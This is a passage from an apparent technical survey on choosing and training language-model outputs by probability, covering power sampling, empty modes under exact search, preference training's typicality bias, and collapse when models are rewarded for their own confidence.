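The largest loss was in mathematics, where the score of a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model fell from 34.1% with ordinary voting to 15.7% with weighted voting. Taking the first of the eight solutions scored 21.5%. Weighted voting imitates a power of 4 by counting each vote in proportion to the cube of the solution's probability, so a solution that is one nat more probable than another gets 20 times the weight. The most probable solution will often outvote the other seven combined. The weighted vote was therefore close to best-of-8 by total log-probability, and for this model it did worse than choosing a solution at random.

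On programming, however, weighting improved two of the three models' results, by 1.4 and 1.8 points. Yang and colleagues also tried a milder weighting that uses each solution's rank instead of its log-probability and stops rewarding solutions above a certain rank. It beat ordinary voting in five of the nine cases, tied in one and never lost by more than about one point, so weak selection by log-probability was again safer than strong selection.

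Zenn and Geiping likewise found that ordinary majority voting usually beat probability-weighted voting when samples were drawn at a low temperature. Voting on power samples improved results on MATH500 but mostly worsened them on the science and general knowledge questions. These results are consistent with the IBM group's argument, because an ordinary vote also relies on the model's probabilities. They suggest that the probability of an answer is a better guide than the probability of any single text that leads to it.

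### Correct answers and good answers

Correctness is a much narrower standard than human judgement. A program that grades mathematics solutions usually checks only the final answer, and a test of computer code usually checks only what the code does. A muddled explanation that ends in the right number gets full marks, as does a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question. Repetition and dullness, the main faults of highly probable stories, don't lower the score if the final answer is right.

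Karan and Du also tested power sampling on general requests, such as writing film reviews or recommendations, using AlpacaEval 2.0. It scored higher than plain sampling for all three models, but for Phi-3.5-mini, sampling at a low temperature scored higher still. GPT-4-turbo, another language model, judged the responses, so these scores are only indirect evidence of what people would prefer. In Zenn and Geiping's study, the results were least favourable when models had to follow instructions about the form of a response. For base models, more probable responses were usually less likely to meet the requirements, while for models with further training, there was a small positive correlation between a response's probability and whether it met them.

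People have rated text from the power distribution in one earlier experiment. Zhang and colleagues tried to draw whole continuations of news articles from it, using a method called selective sampling. If the probability p of a continuation is below the cutoff c, the method accepts it with probability (p/c)^(α−1). The model generates the continuation with probability p, so the probability of generating and accepting it is proportional to p^α. The accepted texts therefore follow the power distribution exactly below the cutoff, but not above it. With α = 2, a continuation three nats below the cutoff has a 5% chance of acceptance.

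Even with the cutoff, these continuations got the lowest ratings in the study. A faulty sampler can't explain this result, because the method has none of the convergence problems that Talwar and colleagues found in later samplers.

There may be another explanation. Under the covariance condition, a higher power improves ratings only if readers prefer the more probable continuations of the same opening. Zhang and colleagues justified their method with a curve that combined continuations of many openings. Part of its rise may reflect openings that are easier to continue well, just as easy questions raise the correlation in a mathematics dataset. Their samples for single openings range from nonsense to sensible text, so differences between openings probably don't explain the whole rise. But selective sampling depends on how strongly ratings and log-probability are related among continuations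 of the same opening, which the experiment did not measure.

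## Whether larger and better-trained models close the gap

A translation model can rank an empty output first because its training was faulty or because the mode, its most probable output, is the wrong target to search for. These two explanations predict different results for better models. If training is at fault, bad modes should become rarer as models fit human text more closely, and a model with accurate probabilities should have almost none. If the mode is the wrong target, a closer fit will help only up to a point. Bad modes should remain wherever a task has many good outputs and the data contains a little low-entropy noise, because the more good outputs there are, the less noise it takes to make a bad one the mode.

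Only models that fit human text more closely provide a direct test of these predictions. Chatbot developers also train their models on instructions and human preferences, deliberately moving the probabilities away from the frequencies of ordinary text.

### Exact search on models with 7 billion parameters

Yoshida and colleagues found a way to run exact search on much larger models than before by storing fewer intermediate results. They applied it to LLaMA-7B and to Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. For each model, they found the most probable response to each of 1,000 instructions from a public collection.

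| Model | Instructions with an empty mode | Typical probability of an empty response |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 70.7% | 1 in 8,850 |
| Alpaca | 16.0% | 1 in 56,000 |
| Guanaco | 7.7% | 1 in 400,000 |

LLaMA still had empty modes despite having 20 times as many parameters as the GPT-2 model in the story experiment. But the smaller models had different tasks, so the figures don't establish a trend with size. LLaMA's 70.7% is also hard to interpret because the model learned from web text, where a page might really end after something that looks like an instruction. For Alpaca and Guanaco, an empty response is clearly a fault, since their fine-tuning examples always included an answer.

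An empty response is about 46 times less probable in Guanaco than in LLaMA, but this alone would not have helped much. If each token of a good answer has a probability of 0.60, as in the earlier translation example, the empty response becomes more probable than the answer once the answer reaches about 25 tokens, rather than about 18. Fine-tuning probably also concentrated the probability on fewer answers, so the best of them scored higher.

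Empty modes were more common for instructions whose human-written answers were longer, although the probability of an empty response stayed level or fell. Only Alpaca, of the three models, showed a clear trend, with the probability falling by a factor of about three. The Chinese–English translation model behaved the same way. *Making the Most of your Model* reports that its probability of an empty output fell only from about 10 in 100,000 for the shortest source sentences to about 9 in 100,000 for the longest. As noted earlier, a fall this slow can't offset the growing number of good translations as sentences get longer.

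Length matters mainly because longer answers can usually vary more. Alpaca's mode is the first 151 tokens of the preamble when it is asked to recite the Declaration of Independence, but is empty when it is asked for a brief paragraph on the benefits of attending Arizona State University. For the recitation to outrank an empty response of typical probability, its tokens must have an average probability of at least 0.93, which is possible only when there is essentially one right answer. Alpaca and Guanaco had empty modes almost only for instructions where the model's entropy was high.

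The noise argument predicts this pattern, but a model that wrongly gives every empty response a probability of 1 in 56,000 would also produce it. Choosing between the explanations requires knowing where the bad output's probability came from.

One of Alpaca's bad modes comes from its training data. The most probable response to 46 of the 1,000 instructions was a tag meaning "no output", which appears 28 times in Alpaca's 52,000 training examples. If the model assigned the tag exactly that probability, its log-probability would be −7.5, and it would outrank any answer less probable than 1 in 1,860. Fitting the same data more closely would therefore not remove this kind of mode.

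Translation data contains similar noise. In Europarl, a widely used collection of European Parliament proceedings, 0.39% of the 1.9 million German–English pairs have German text but no English text, which makes the empty text the most common English "translation" in the collection. A model that reproduced this rate would rank the empty text above any translation with a probability below 1 in 256. Developers can filter out empty texts, but translations cut off after a word or two are harder to find.

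Some of LLaMA's non-empty modes were also bad. When Yoshida and colleagues blocked empty responses, 17.2% of its modes were a LaTeX command that ends a block of code. Among ten randomly chosen non-empty modes, four repeated all or part of the instruction. The fine-tuned models did better, with nine good responses out of ten for Alpaca and eight for Guanaco, though some of Guanaco's contained factual errors. The translation and story models showed no common fault besides emptiness, so fixing the length would solve less of the problem for these larger models.

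### A translation model that nearly fits its data

A more direct test is to reduce the model's errors and see whether exact search still harms translation quality. He, Sun and colleagues (2023) did this for English and German in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Curse and Search Errors with Model Errors*. They first tested an ordinary Transformer on unseen news. They then trained a version without label smoothing or dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) until it predicted about 95% of its training tokens correctly, and tested it on 2,000 sentences from its training data. They required exact search to return a translation at least a quarter as long as the source, which ruled out empty outputs.

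| Test | BLEU, beam size 5 | BLEU, exact search | Loss | Sentences where exact search did worse / better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, unseen news | 30.5 | 27.3 | 3.2 | 431 / 250 of 2,319 |
| English–German, training sentences | 53.8 | 52.5 | 1.3 | 259 / 135 of 2,000 |
| German–English, unseen news | 35.7 | 32.8 | 2.9 | 424 / 250 of 2,375 |
| German–English, training sentences | 60.2 | 58.5 | 1.7 | 264 / 113 of 2,000 |

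The loss shrank by 41% to 58% but did not disappear. The true reduction may be larger. After nearly 100 days of exact search, more than a fifth of the news sentences were unfinished. The researchers had left the sentences with the least probable translations until last, and exact search usually does the most harm on those.

He and colleagues conclude that seeking higher probabilities is a poor way to improve translation, even with an accurate model. This is reasonable as a conclusion about decoding, but their test doesn't show which of the two views is right. A model that gets 95% of tokens right after a correct beginning still makes many errors over a sentence. If the errors were independent, it would get all the tokens in a 25-token sentence right only 28% of the time. Defenders of better training can therefore attribute the remaining loss to these errors. The improvement is also consistent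 with the other view, because a model that has partly memorised one translation for each source sentence no longer faces an open task. Fitting a sample of translations more closely is different from learning how often people would choose each possible translation.

In another experiment, they saved the ordinary model every 10,000 steps during training and found no strong correlation between its accuracy and how much BLEU fell when the beam widened from 5 to 100. The wider beam found better candidates as the model improved, but choosing by probability did not select them.

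They also found that human translations usually scored below beam search's output, even with the more accurate model. In one case, the only difference was "in the countries concerned" versus "of the countries concerned", yet the human version was about 90 times less probable. This is weaker evidence of a problem than it looks, because a human translation is one choice among many, and even a perfect model would often rank it below the most probable one.

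### Beam search with current models

Narrow beams still work well for translation. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) reports that beam search with a beam of 5 consistently gave better translations than sampling for models including TowerInstruct-7B and a fine-tuned Llama 3. Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, tested beams of 1 to 7 with the translation model NLLB-200 and found that the best size varied widely across 124 target languages. They didn't try wider beams because earlier work had found them ineffective.

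Widening a narrow beam can even fix outputs that are too short. *Unfragmenting Nawatl NMT* (2026) describes a translation system for Nawatl, an Indigenous language of Mexico, that sometimes stopped in the middle of a word. This was a search error rather than a bad mode, since the complete word had the higher score but a narrow beam dropped it too early. Increasing the beam size from 4 to 8 removed these errors from the test set of short inputs.

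With multilingual models, wide beams also failed in a new way, by producing output in the wrong language. Yang, Lee and Tadepalli (2024), in *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation*, studied language pairs for which their model had seen no direct training examples. In German–French translation, widening the beam from 5 to 20 raised the share of outputs in the wrong language from 23.1% to 41.4% and lowered BLEU from 17.3 to 14.3. Most of these wrong-language outputs were in English or copied the source, and as with the copies described earlier, the model assigned low probability mainly to their first word. When the researchers added a score for being in the right language, wider beams no longer did this damage, which fits Yoshida and colleagues' proposal to rule out bad outputs before searching.

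*Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding, still describes beam search as prone to repetition and poorly suited to open-ended writing such as stories and dialogue. Chatbots produce good text at very low temperatures, but this is little evidence of what their modes are like. In *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies*, Kempton and Burrell (2025) prove that as the temperature approaches zero, sampling one token at a time converges to greedy decoding, which often misses the mode.

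Nobody appears to have run exact search on the large chatbots of 2025 and 2026. Yoshida and colleagues studied three 7-billion-parameter models that generated English text and had no preference training, and the researchers could not search for LLaMA's most probable response of a given length. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) explains that finding the most probable text can be hard in general, even when each next-token probability is easy to compute. Better models may make the search even harder. When an empty response is very probable, the search can discard most alternatives early. If the most probable response is instead a 200-token answer with a log-probability of −60, the search may have to examine every partial response with a log-probability above −60.

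### Reward and the original model's probabilities

Preference training changes what log-probability means. Developers typically adjust the language model to earn a high score from a reward model without straying too far from its original behaviour. If p is the original model, q the new one and r(y) the reward for output y, the training maximises

average reward − β × KL(q‖p)

where β sets the penalty for moving away from p. The best possible q is

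q(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this formula shows why. The objective for any other model equals β log Z minus β times its divergence from this q, and a divergence is never negative.

Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, derive a consequence for text sampled from q. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

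log p(y) + r(y)/β = log q(y) + log Z

Averaged over many samples from q, log q(y) approaches −H, where H is the entropy of q. Therefore

average log p + (average reward)/β ≈ log Z − H

The right-hand side is a constant for a given model and prompt. If β is 0.1, a batch of texts whose average log-probability under the original model is 5 nats lower should have an average reward 0.5 higher. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that the average over N samples misses the constant by ε or more is at most V/(Nε²), where V is the variance of log q(y). With a variance of 400 and 10,000 samples, the chance of missing by one nat or more is at most 4%.

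#### Why the correlation reverses

Tan and colleagues tested the trade-off on a preference-trained version of Llama 2 7B. They generated 2,000 responses with each of 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature, then resampled these to form many large batches. The correlation between average log-probability under the original model and average reward was −0.93 across batches, while the rank correlation across single responses was +0.38. An artificial model with 1,000 possible outputs gave similar results, −0.92 and +0.43.

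A reversal of this sort is called Simpson's paradox. The following invented numbers produce one.

| Temperature | Log-probability and reward of three responses | Average log-probability | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −80 and 1.0; −50 and 2.0; −20 and 3.0 | −50 | 2.0 |
| High | −90 and 1.2; −60 and 2.2; −30 and 3.2 | −60 | 2.2 |

More probable responses tend to receive higher rewards, both at each temperature and across all six responses. But raising the temperature lowers every log-probability and slightly raises every reward, so the averages move in opposite directions.

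Tan and colleagues say the positive correlation arises because the original model had probably seen helpful text in training. They attribute the negative correlation to the constant sum, but that does not fully explain it. If all batches came from the same sampling setting, their averages would have the same correlation as single responses, because averaging divides the covariance and both variances by the same number. The reversal in the Llama experiment therefore depends on comparing different settings. Changing the temperature also changes the average of log q, so the sum need not stay constant across settings. The experiment did find a strong negative correlation across these settings, but the formula alone does not guarantee one. Reward is also only a model's estimate of what people would prefer.

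The formula for q shows how preference training can repair a bad mode. In the earlier translation example, a good output of 20 tokens scored 1.01 nats below the empty one. After ideal preference training, it scores higher than the empty output if its reward is more than 1.01β greater. The reward gap must exceed 11.2β at 40 tokens and about 93β at 200 tokens. Even ideal training could leave an empty mode for a long, open task if β is large or the rewards are too close together. Where training does remove the empty mode, the probabilities improve because raters dislike empty responses, without becoming more accurate about human text.

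### A preference for familiar text

The raters' own taste may also favour probable text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and connect it with findings in psychology that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. They model the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log p(y) + noise

where r_true is the real usefulness of the response and α is the strength of the bias.

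The estimates of α come from 6,874 pairs of responses in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated both correctness and overall helpfulness. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, but raters still tended to find the more probable one more helpful. α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with probabilities from one large base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with those from another. This is good evidence that log-probability tracks human ratings among ordinary responses. It's weaker evidence of bias, because the more probable response might also have been clearer or better organised, which are real advantages that a correctness rating doesn't measure.

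Putting this reward into the formula for q, and leaving out the noise, gives

q(y) ∝ p(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

When several responses are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so q becomes the power distribution among them. Preference training then sharpens the model even if the reward model has learned the raters' choices perfectly.

The size of the effect is uncertain. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the power would be 6.7, and a joke that was twice as probable as another before training would become 104 times as probable. But the researchers estimated α from log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total. For a 100-token response, the same estimate would give a power of only 1.06 and a ratio of 2.1. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect better than the claim that it accounts for most of the lost variety.

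In an example of this loss from *Verbalized Sampling*, five separate requests for a joke about coffee all return the same one, in which the coffee files a police report because it "got mugged". The paper proposes asking for five jokes with their probabilities in a single request. In creative writing, this method increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and raised human ratings by 25.7%. The probabilities may not be essential, since asking for just a list of answers worked about as well or better in tests reported in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026).

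Other work confirms that preference training often narrows the output, but the explanations differ. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research by Liu in which training on examples preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. After preference training, repeated answers to 40% to 79% of the questions in a truthfulness test all had essentially the same meaning. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* attributes the narrowing to the KL penalty instead of the raters. That penalty combines a reward for entropy with a reward for text to which the original model assigns high probability, and the paper proposes weighting the two separately. If the weights are b for entropy and c for probability, the power on p becomes c/b, so a developer could offset typicality bias by setting c/b below one.

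A model's output does not inevitably become less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models are more varied than the human data they should match, and that further training on examples can correct both too much and too little variety.

### What the evidence decides

Neither view explains all the bad modes. Alpaca's "no output" tag came from its training data, so even a model that fit its data perfectly would have some bad modes. Yoshida and colleagues' story model often had empty modes after training on clean data, which they themselves attribute to model error. Results from He and colleagues also suggest that better models reduce the harm, though memorisation may explain part of the improvement.

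A cleaner test would be to train models of several sizes on the same filtered data and run exact search on the same prompts, some with one right answer and some with many. If empty and copied modes disappeared from the prompts with many right answers as the models grew, faulty training would be the better explanation. If the frequency of these modes levelled off and matched the remaining noise in the data, the mode would be the wrong target. Existing studies change the data, the task or the type of training along with the model, so they can't settle how much each cause contributes.

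The case against always choosing the most probable output, or mode, is stronger for creative writing because it doesn't depend on noise or errors. Preference training can make a chatbot's most probable joke a good one, but a user who asks for five jokes still wants five different ones.

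## What happens when a model is trained to raise its own log-probability

Power sampling searches for probable outputs without changing the model. Developers can go further by training the model to produce outputs in which it is more confident. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program samples outputs, gives each one a reward and adjusts the model to make the better-rewarded outputs more probable. The reward usually depends on a person's judgement or a check against a known answer, but here it is the model's own confidence. This method appeals to developers because it doesn't require correct answers, which are expensive to collect and may not exist for the hardest problems.

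### Confidence as a reward

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compare five such rewards. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program can check.) In the table, y is an output of n tokens, pₜ is the model's next-token distribution at step t, Hₜ is its entropy, and U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

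| Reward | Formula | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | p(y) | More probable tokens, and fewer of them |
| Average log-probability | log p(y) / n | More probable tokens |
| Negative entropy | −(1/n) Σ Hₜ | Less doubt about each next token |
| Self-certainty | (1/n) Σ KL(U‖pₜ) | Next-token probabilities further from equal |
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common one among the samples, otherwise 0 | Agreement between samples |

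The first two depend on which tokens the model writes, while negative entropy and self-certainty depend on all the next-token probabilities at each step. In the running example, "is", "sleeps" and "naps" have probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 after "The dog". The log-probability is −0.69 if the model writes "is" and −3.00 if it writes "naps", but the negative entropy is −0.86 either way.

Self-certainty weights every token equally, so it depends heavily on the least likely ones. If these three words were the entire vocabulary, self-certainty would be 0.40 and negative entropy would be −0.86. If most of the probability of "naps" then moved to "is", leaving "naps" with 0.005, self-certainty would rise to 1.14, but negative entropy would rise only to −0.72.

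### Why the optimum is a single output

Suppose that a frozen copy of the original model, p, scores the outputs of the model in training, q. The average reward is then

Σ q(y) log p(y)

The expected reward is a weighted average of fixed scores, so it is linear in q. It can't exceed the largest score, and it reaches that score only when all the weight is on the top-scoring output. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) prove this for a single token in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, where the best strategy is always to write the most probable token. After "The dog", sampling from p gives an average reward of −0.86, while always writing "is" gives −0.69. By the same argument, the best strategy for whole outputs is always to produce the mode, so a translation model whose mode is empty would learn to return nothing.

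In many experiments the current model scores its own outputs, so the scores change during training. If q(y) is the probability the model gives to output y, the average reward is Σ q(y) log q(y), which is minus the entropy of q. Its maximum is zero, and a model reaches it by giving any single output a probability of 1. A model that always wrote the same correct proof would earn the same reward as one that always wrote the same line of gibberish. The reward therefore doesn't determine which output the model converges to, and the result depends on where training starts.

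He and colleagues prove a similar result for majority voting on a single problem. If each round of training reached its optimum, it would multiply the odds of the most common answer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous round's model. With β = 1, if that answer started with a probability of 40%, it would reach 64% after one round, 83% after two and 93% after three. With more rounds, its probability approaches 100%, although the model may still word its solution in different ways.

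The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every round makes some progress. He et al. checked both assumptions on four mathematics problems, with 1,024 samples per step. The majority answer's share of the samples rose from between 7% and 15% at the start to more than 98% after 50 steps.

### What a penalty can and can't prevent

The usual safeguard is a penalty for leaving the original model, as in preference training. With reward r(y) and penalty β × KL(q‖p), the best q is proportional to p(y) × exp(r(y)/β), as the previous section showed. Talwar and colleagues set the reward to β(α − 1) log p(y), which turns this into p(y)^α, the power distribution. If the reward is simply log p(y), the power is

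α = 1 + 1/β

The penalty therefore sets how far training pushes log-probability. With β = 1 the power is 2, and with β = 1/3 it is 4, the value common in power sampling. With β = 0.1 it is 11, so an output that was twice as probable as another becomes 2,048 times as probable.

Talwar and colleagues used this reward to train the models described earlier, one of which collapsed into very short responses. Stopping early also helped their instruction-trained model. When they allowed many attempts at each mathematics problem, training to a power of 1.5 increased the share of problems it solved at least once, but higher powers reduced that share. Mild sharpening seems to have made some rare correct solutions easier to sample, while stronger sharpening removed variety.

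These results need a frozen scorer. If the current model scores itself, substituting log q(y) for the reward gives the objective

β × (average of log p) − (1 − β) × H(q)

where H(q) is the entropy of q. When β is below 1, putting all the probability on the mode of p maximises both terms at once. A weak penalty then selects which single output wins but doesn't preserve any variety. Only a β above 1 leads to a power distribution, with power β/(β − 1).

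He and colleagues used a penalty of 0.005. When the reward was majority voting, the penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. It did little for the other rewards, except self-certainty. They point out that such penalties suit a fixed reward, but here the reward changes as the model changes. The algebra above covers only log-probability, but it fits their results.

### Early gains in mathematics

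In 2025, several groups reported that models got better at mathematics after training on majority votes, negative entropy or self-certainty. Talwar and colleagues reported that training on self-certainty worked as well as training on checked answers when the test problems resembled the training problems.

He et al. reproduced the early part of this pattern. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems with majority voting as the reward. At first, it matched or outperformed the same model trained on correct answers on three sets of competition problems.

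In another experiment, two models were trained on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition without being shown the answers, then tested on the same problems. After training, 68.1% of the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions were correct, while a majority vote among 1,024 solutions from the original model scored 50.8%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the figures were 48.9% and 37.3%.

Sharpening the model's answers to each problem towards the majority answer could at best match the majority vote, so the rest of the gain must have another source. The most likely source is that training on one problem changes the answers to others. He and colleagues found direct signs of this. When they trained on one problem at a time, using average log-probability as the reward, the model's greedy answer changed between right and wrong in only three of 25 cases. But when they trained on each of six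 problems for which the highest-scoring solution was mostly wrong, the model began to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong.

The gains depend on the model's confidence agreeing with correctness on enough problems, but they are weaker evidence of that agreement than they seem, because a model can improve under a confidence reward for reasons that have little to do with confidence. An earlier study that He and colleagues cite attributes early gains partly to learning the expected answer format. Talwar and colleagues cite work in which rewards that were barely or even negatively correlated with correctness also improved mathematics scores.

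### Collapse

As training on the 17,000 problems continued, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. He et al. varied the temperature, batch size, penalty and number of samples for all five rewards, and nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

The rewards failed in different ways, two of which also occur in decoding. Training on probability produced answers that were too short, since every additional token lowers the reward. Training on average log-probability or negative entropy produced repetition. Averaging removes the advantage of short answers, but a loop of tokens with probabilities of 0.99 gets an average log-probability of −0.01 per token, while ordinary text with token probabilities of 0.95 gets −0.05.

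He et al. suggest that normalising for length would probably reduce the first problem. But in their results, average log-probability, which is already normalised for length, still failed because the model repeated itself. Self-certainty and majority voting declined more slowly. The majority vote depends only on the final answer, so a model can't raise its score just by writing less or repeating itself.

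With 32 samples voting on each problem's answer, training collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 it collapsed within 220. With eight or fewer, it stayed stable for a full pass through the data. A larger sample gives a better estimate of the majority answer, so in these runs measuring the proxy more accurately made training collapse sooner.

How long training ran before collapse also depended on the starting model. Among seven models, those that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training with correct answers. Larger models did not always last longer, as the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model collapsed earlier than the 1.7-billion-parameter one. Models that had already been trained on worked examples generally lasted longer than base models.

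The number of different training problems had the clearest effect on whether a run collapsed. In experiments by He and colleagues, every run had 600 steps of 32 problems each. Runs with 32 or 128 different problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. The model saw each problem 600 times when there were 32 and only about once when there were 16,384, so repeating the same problems too often can't be the cause of the collapse. When the majority answer was wrong for almost all of 32 problems, the model became certain of those wrong answers, but its scores on two competition sets still improved.

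He et al. suggest that training on a small set of problems changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. This describes how the runs differ, but it doesn't explain why training on more problems should make all the answers worse.

### How problems pull one another towards the same answer

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers the explanation that a parameter affecting every answer, such as one that favours a particular number, receives a training signal from all the problems, while a parameter specific to one problem receives a signal only from that problem.

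Ding's simplest model has N problems with two possible answers, plus and minus. For each problem, p is the probability of plus and z is its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Training draws three answers and rewards those that match the majority. On average, this changes z in proportion to

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

F is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so a problem on its own moves towards whichever answer it already favours. When the problems share a parameter of strength λ, the total change in the log-odds of problem i is proportional to

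F(zᵢ)/N + λ² × (average of F over all problems)

If half the problems lean towards plus and half towards minus, the average of F is zero. Suppose chance then shifts every problem slightly towards plus. While the probabilities are between 21% and 79%, F increases with z, so the push from problems that lean towards plus gets stronger and the push from those that lean towards minus gets weaker. The average becomes positive and moves every problem further towards plus. Outside that range, F falls as z rises, and the common shift shrinks.

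The outcome depends on a race. Each problem escapes the uncertain range by becoming more confident in its own answer, which takes time proportional to N. The common shift grows at a rate that does not depend on N. With more problems it has longer to grow, and above a critical number it overturns the minority:

N_c ≈ log(1/δ) / (λ² × log(F*/F₀))

δ is the size of the initial imbalance due to chance, F* is the largest value of F, about 0.096, and F₀ is the value of F at the starting level of confidence. In Ding's simulations, the effective numerator was about 2.6. If λ is 0.1 and each problem's preferred answer starts with a probability of 62%, F₀ is 0.058 and the critical number is about 510. In the simulations, it was 536.

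In these simulations, the model's preferred answer was initially correct for 80% of problems. In runs that collapsed, the reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.50, because the model gave the same answer to every problem. Below the critical number, the same procedure made each answer more certain and accuracy stayed near 0.80. The reward was agreement with the majority vote rather than log-probability, but both measure the model's confidence in its own answers.

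Ding then trained a small Transformer to say whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. One version, which cancelled any change that would shift all the answers in the same direction, never collapsed. Adding a shared bias brought the collapse back, and with a strong enough bias almost every run failed. This is good evidence that coupling can cause the collapse.

The theory was less successful at predicting individual outcomes. Ding measured each network after brief training with correct answers and before any reinforcement learning. Predictions from those measurements were right about 71% of the time, no better than always predicting collapse. Ding did not test a pretrained language model. The theory also predicts that drawing more samples per problem should raise the critical number of problems, whereas He and colleagues found that more samples brought collapse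 in fewer steps. These are different quantities, but the two results are hard to reconcile.

In a further experiment, Ding tried to repair the proxy by adding a reward for keeping the two answers equally common across problems. The Transformer stopped giving the same answer to every problem, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it learned another rule unrelated to the sums.

These results strengthen the Goodhart reading, because accuracy and reward diverge within a single run as optimization pressure grows. They also involve more than the selection of extreme outputs. Training a model on its own scores changes the scorer, which is closer to causal failure than anything in decoding. Sharpening describes well what happens on each individual problem, but it leaves out the effects of shared parameters, which seem to explain both the surprising gains and the collapse.

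One response is to use outside evidence. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence. In *DE-Venus*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present training software that can use confidence rewards for unlabelled problems and checked answers for the rest. They report that some configurations using only 10% of the labels beat training with all of them.

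### Triviality bias in writing

Wang and colleagues tried the same approach on essays, stories and other open-ended writing, which, unlike mathematics problems, have no single right answer against which to check the model's confidence. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 examples of good writing to make a specialist model. They then continued with reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps, using the frozen specialist's average log-probability per token as the reward.

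Most benchmark scores rose, but the entropy of the model's next-token choices kept falling. Wang and colleagues call this drift towards predictable, formulaic text "triviality bias". Their evidence is the fall in entropy and a set of printed examples in which the trained model used more repetitive phrasing. They did not ask people to judge how formulaic the texts were. The scorer was frozen, so a changing reward can't explain the drift, but the linear argument above predicts it.

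Their correction compares the specialist with the generalist, the same model before it learned from the writing examples. If a token has probability s under the specialist and g under the generalist, its reward is

log s + 3 × (1 − s)² × log(s/g)

The ratio s/g is high for tokens that the writing examples made more likely. The factor (1 − s)² nearly removes the correction for tokens that were already almost certain. The next table uses invented probabilities.

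| Token | Specialist | Generalist | Log-probability reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Word typical of good writing | 0.30 | 0.10 | −1.20 | 0.41 |
| Equally likely under both | 0.30 | 0.30 | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| Word less common in good writing | 0.10 | 0.30 | −2.30 | −4.97 |

The stock phrase scores clearly higher on log-probability alone, but after the correction the word typical of good writing scores higher, even though it is only a third as probable. The method averages these rewards over the text. It also includes a good reference text in each group of outputs it compares, so reinforcement learning still relies on some outside examples.

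| Training | LongBench-Write | HelloBench, open questions | HelloBench, continuing a narrative | WritingBench, average of six fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.7 | 72.0 | 76.3 | 57.7 |
| Writing examples | 83.1 | 73.7 | 85.8 | 68.0 |
| Then log-probability reward | 84.5 | 79.0 | 84.7 | 70.0 |
| Then corrected reward | 86.3 | 81.1 | 86.4 | 71.5 |

Most of the improvement came from the examples, except on open questions. The log-probability reward raised scores slightly on most tests but lowered the score for continuing a narrative. The corrected reward did better on every test. When Wang and colleagues started from DeepWriter-8B, a model already trained for writing, the log-probability reward lowered its literature and arts score from 70.6 to 69.6, while the corrected reward raised it to 74.2. In mathematics, where the best answer is easier to define, the correction added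 only 1.3 points to one model's average and 1.7 to another's.

The judges were language models, not people, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored LongBench-Write and WritingBench, and GPT-4o scored HelloBench. A judge model may itself favour familiar wording, so the scores could understate how much a reader would mind the templates.

Another test compared the rewards with the sentences that three language models picked as the best in 10,000 texts. The average log-probability per token barely differed between the chosen sentences (−1.11) and the others (−1.08), while the corrected reward was higher for the chosen sentences (−0.80) than for the others (−0.93). When Wang and colleagues selected the same number of top-scoring sentences by each reward, they found 20.7% of the chosen sentences with log-probability and 35.8% with the corrected reward.

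The correction slowed the loss of entropy but did not remove its cause. The new reward is still a fixed score for each output, so without a penalty the optimum is still a single output. The paper also argues that varied texts receive a systematically higher corrected reward, but the derivation treats every correction as positive, when the correction is negative for any token that the specialist makes less likely.

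Log-probability remained an essential part of the reward. When Wang and colleagues removed it and kept only the correction, the LongBench-Write score fell to 76.2, below the 83.1 the model had scored before any reinforcement learning.

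## Whether scores learned from people escape the problem

Most of the rewards in the previous section measured a model's confidence in its own output. An alternative is to rank outputs by a score closer to human judgement, such as a translation metric or a reward model trained on people's choices. These scores rarely favour an empty output, but they are still proxies, and several groups have measured what happens when a decoder or a training run optimises them heavily.

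### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

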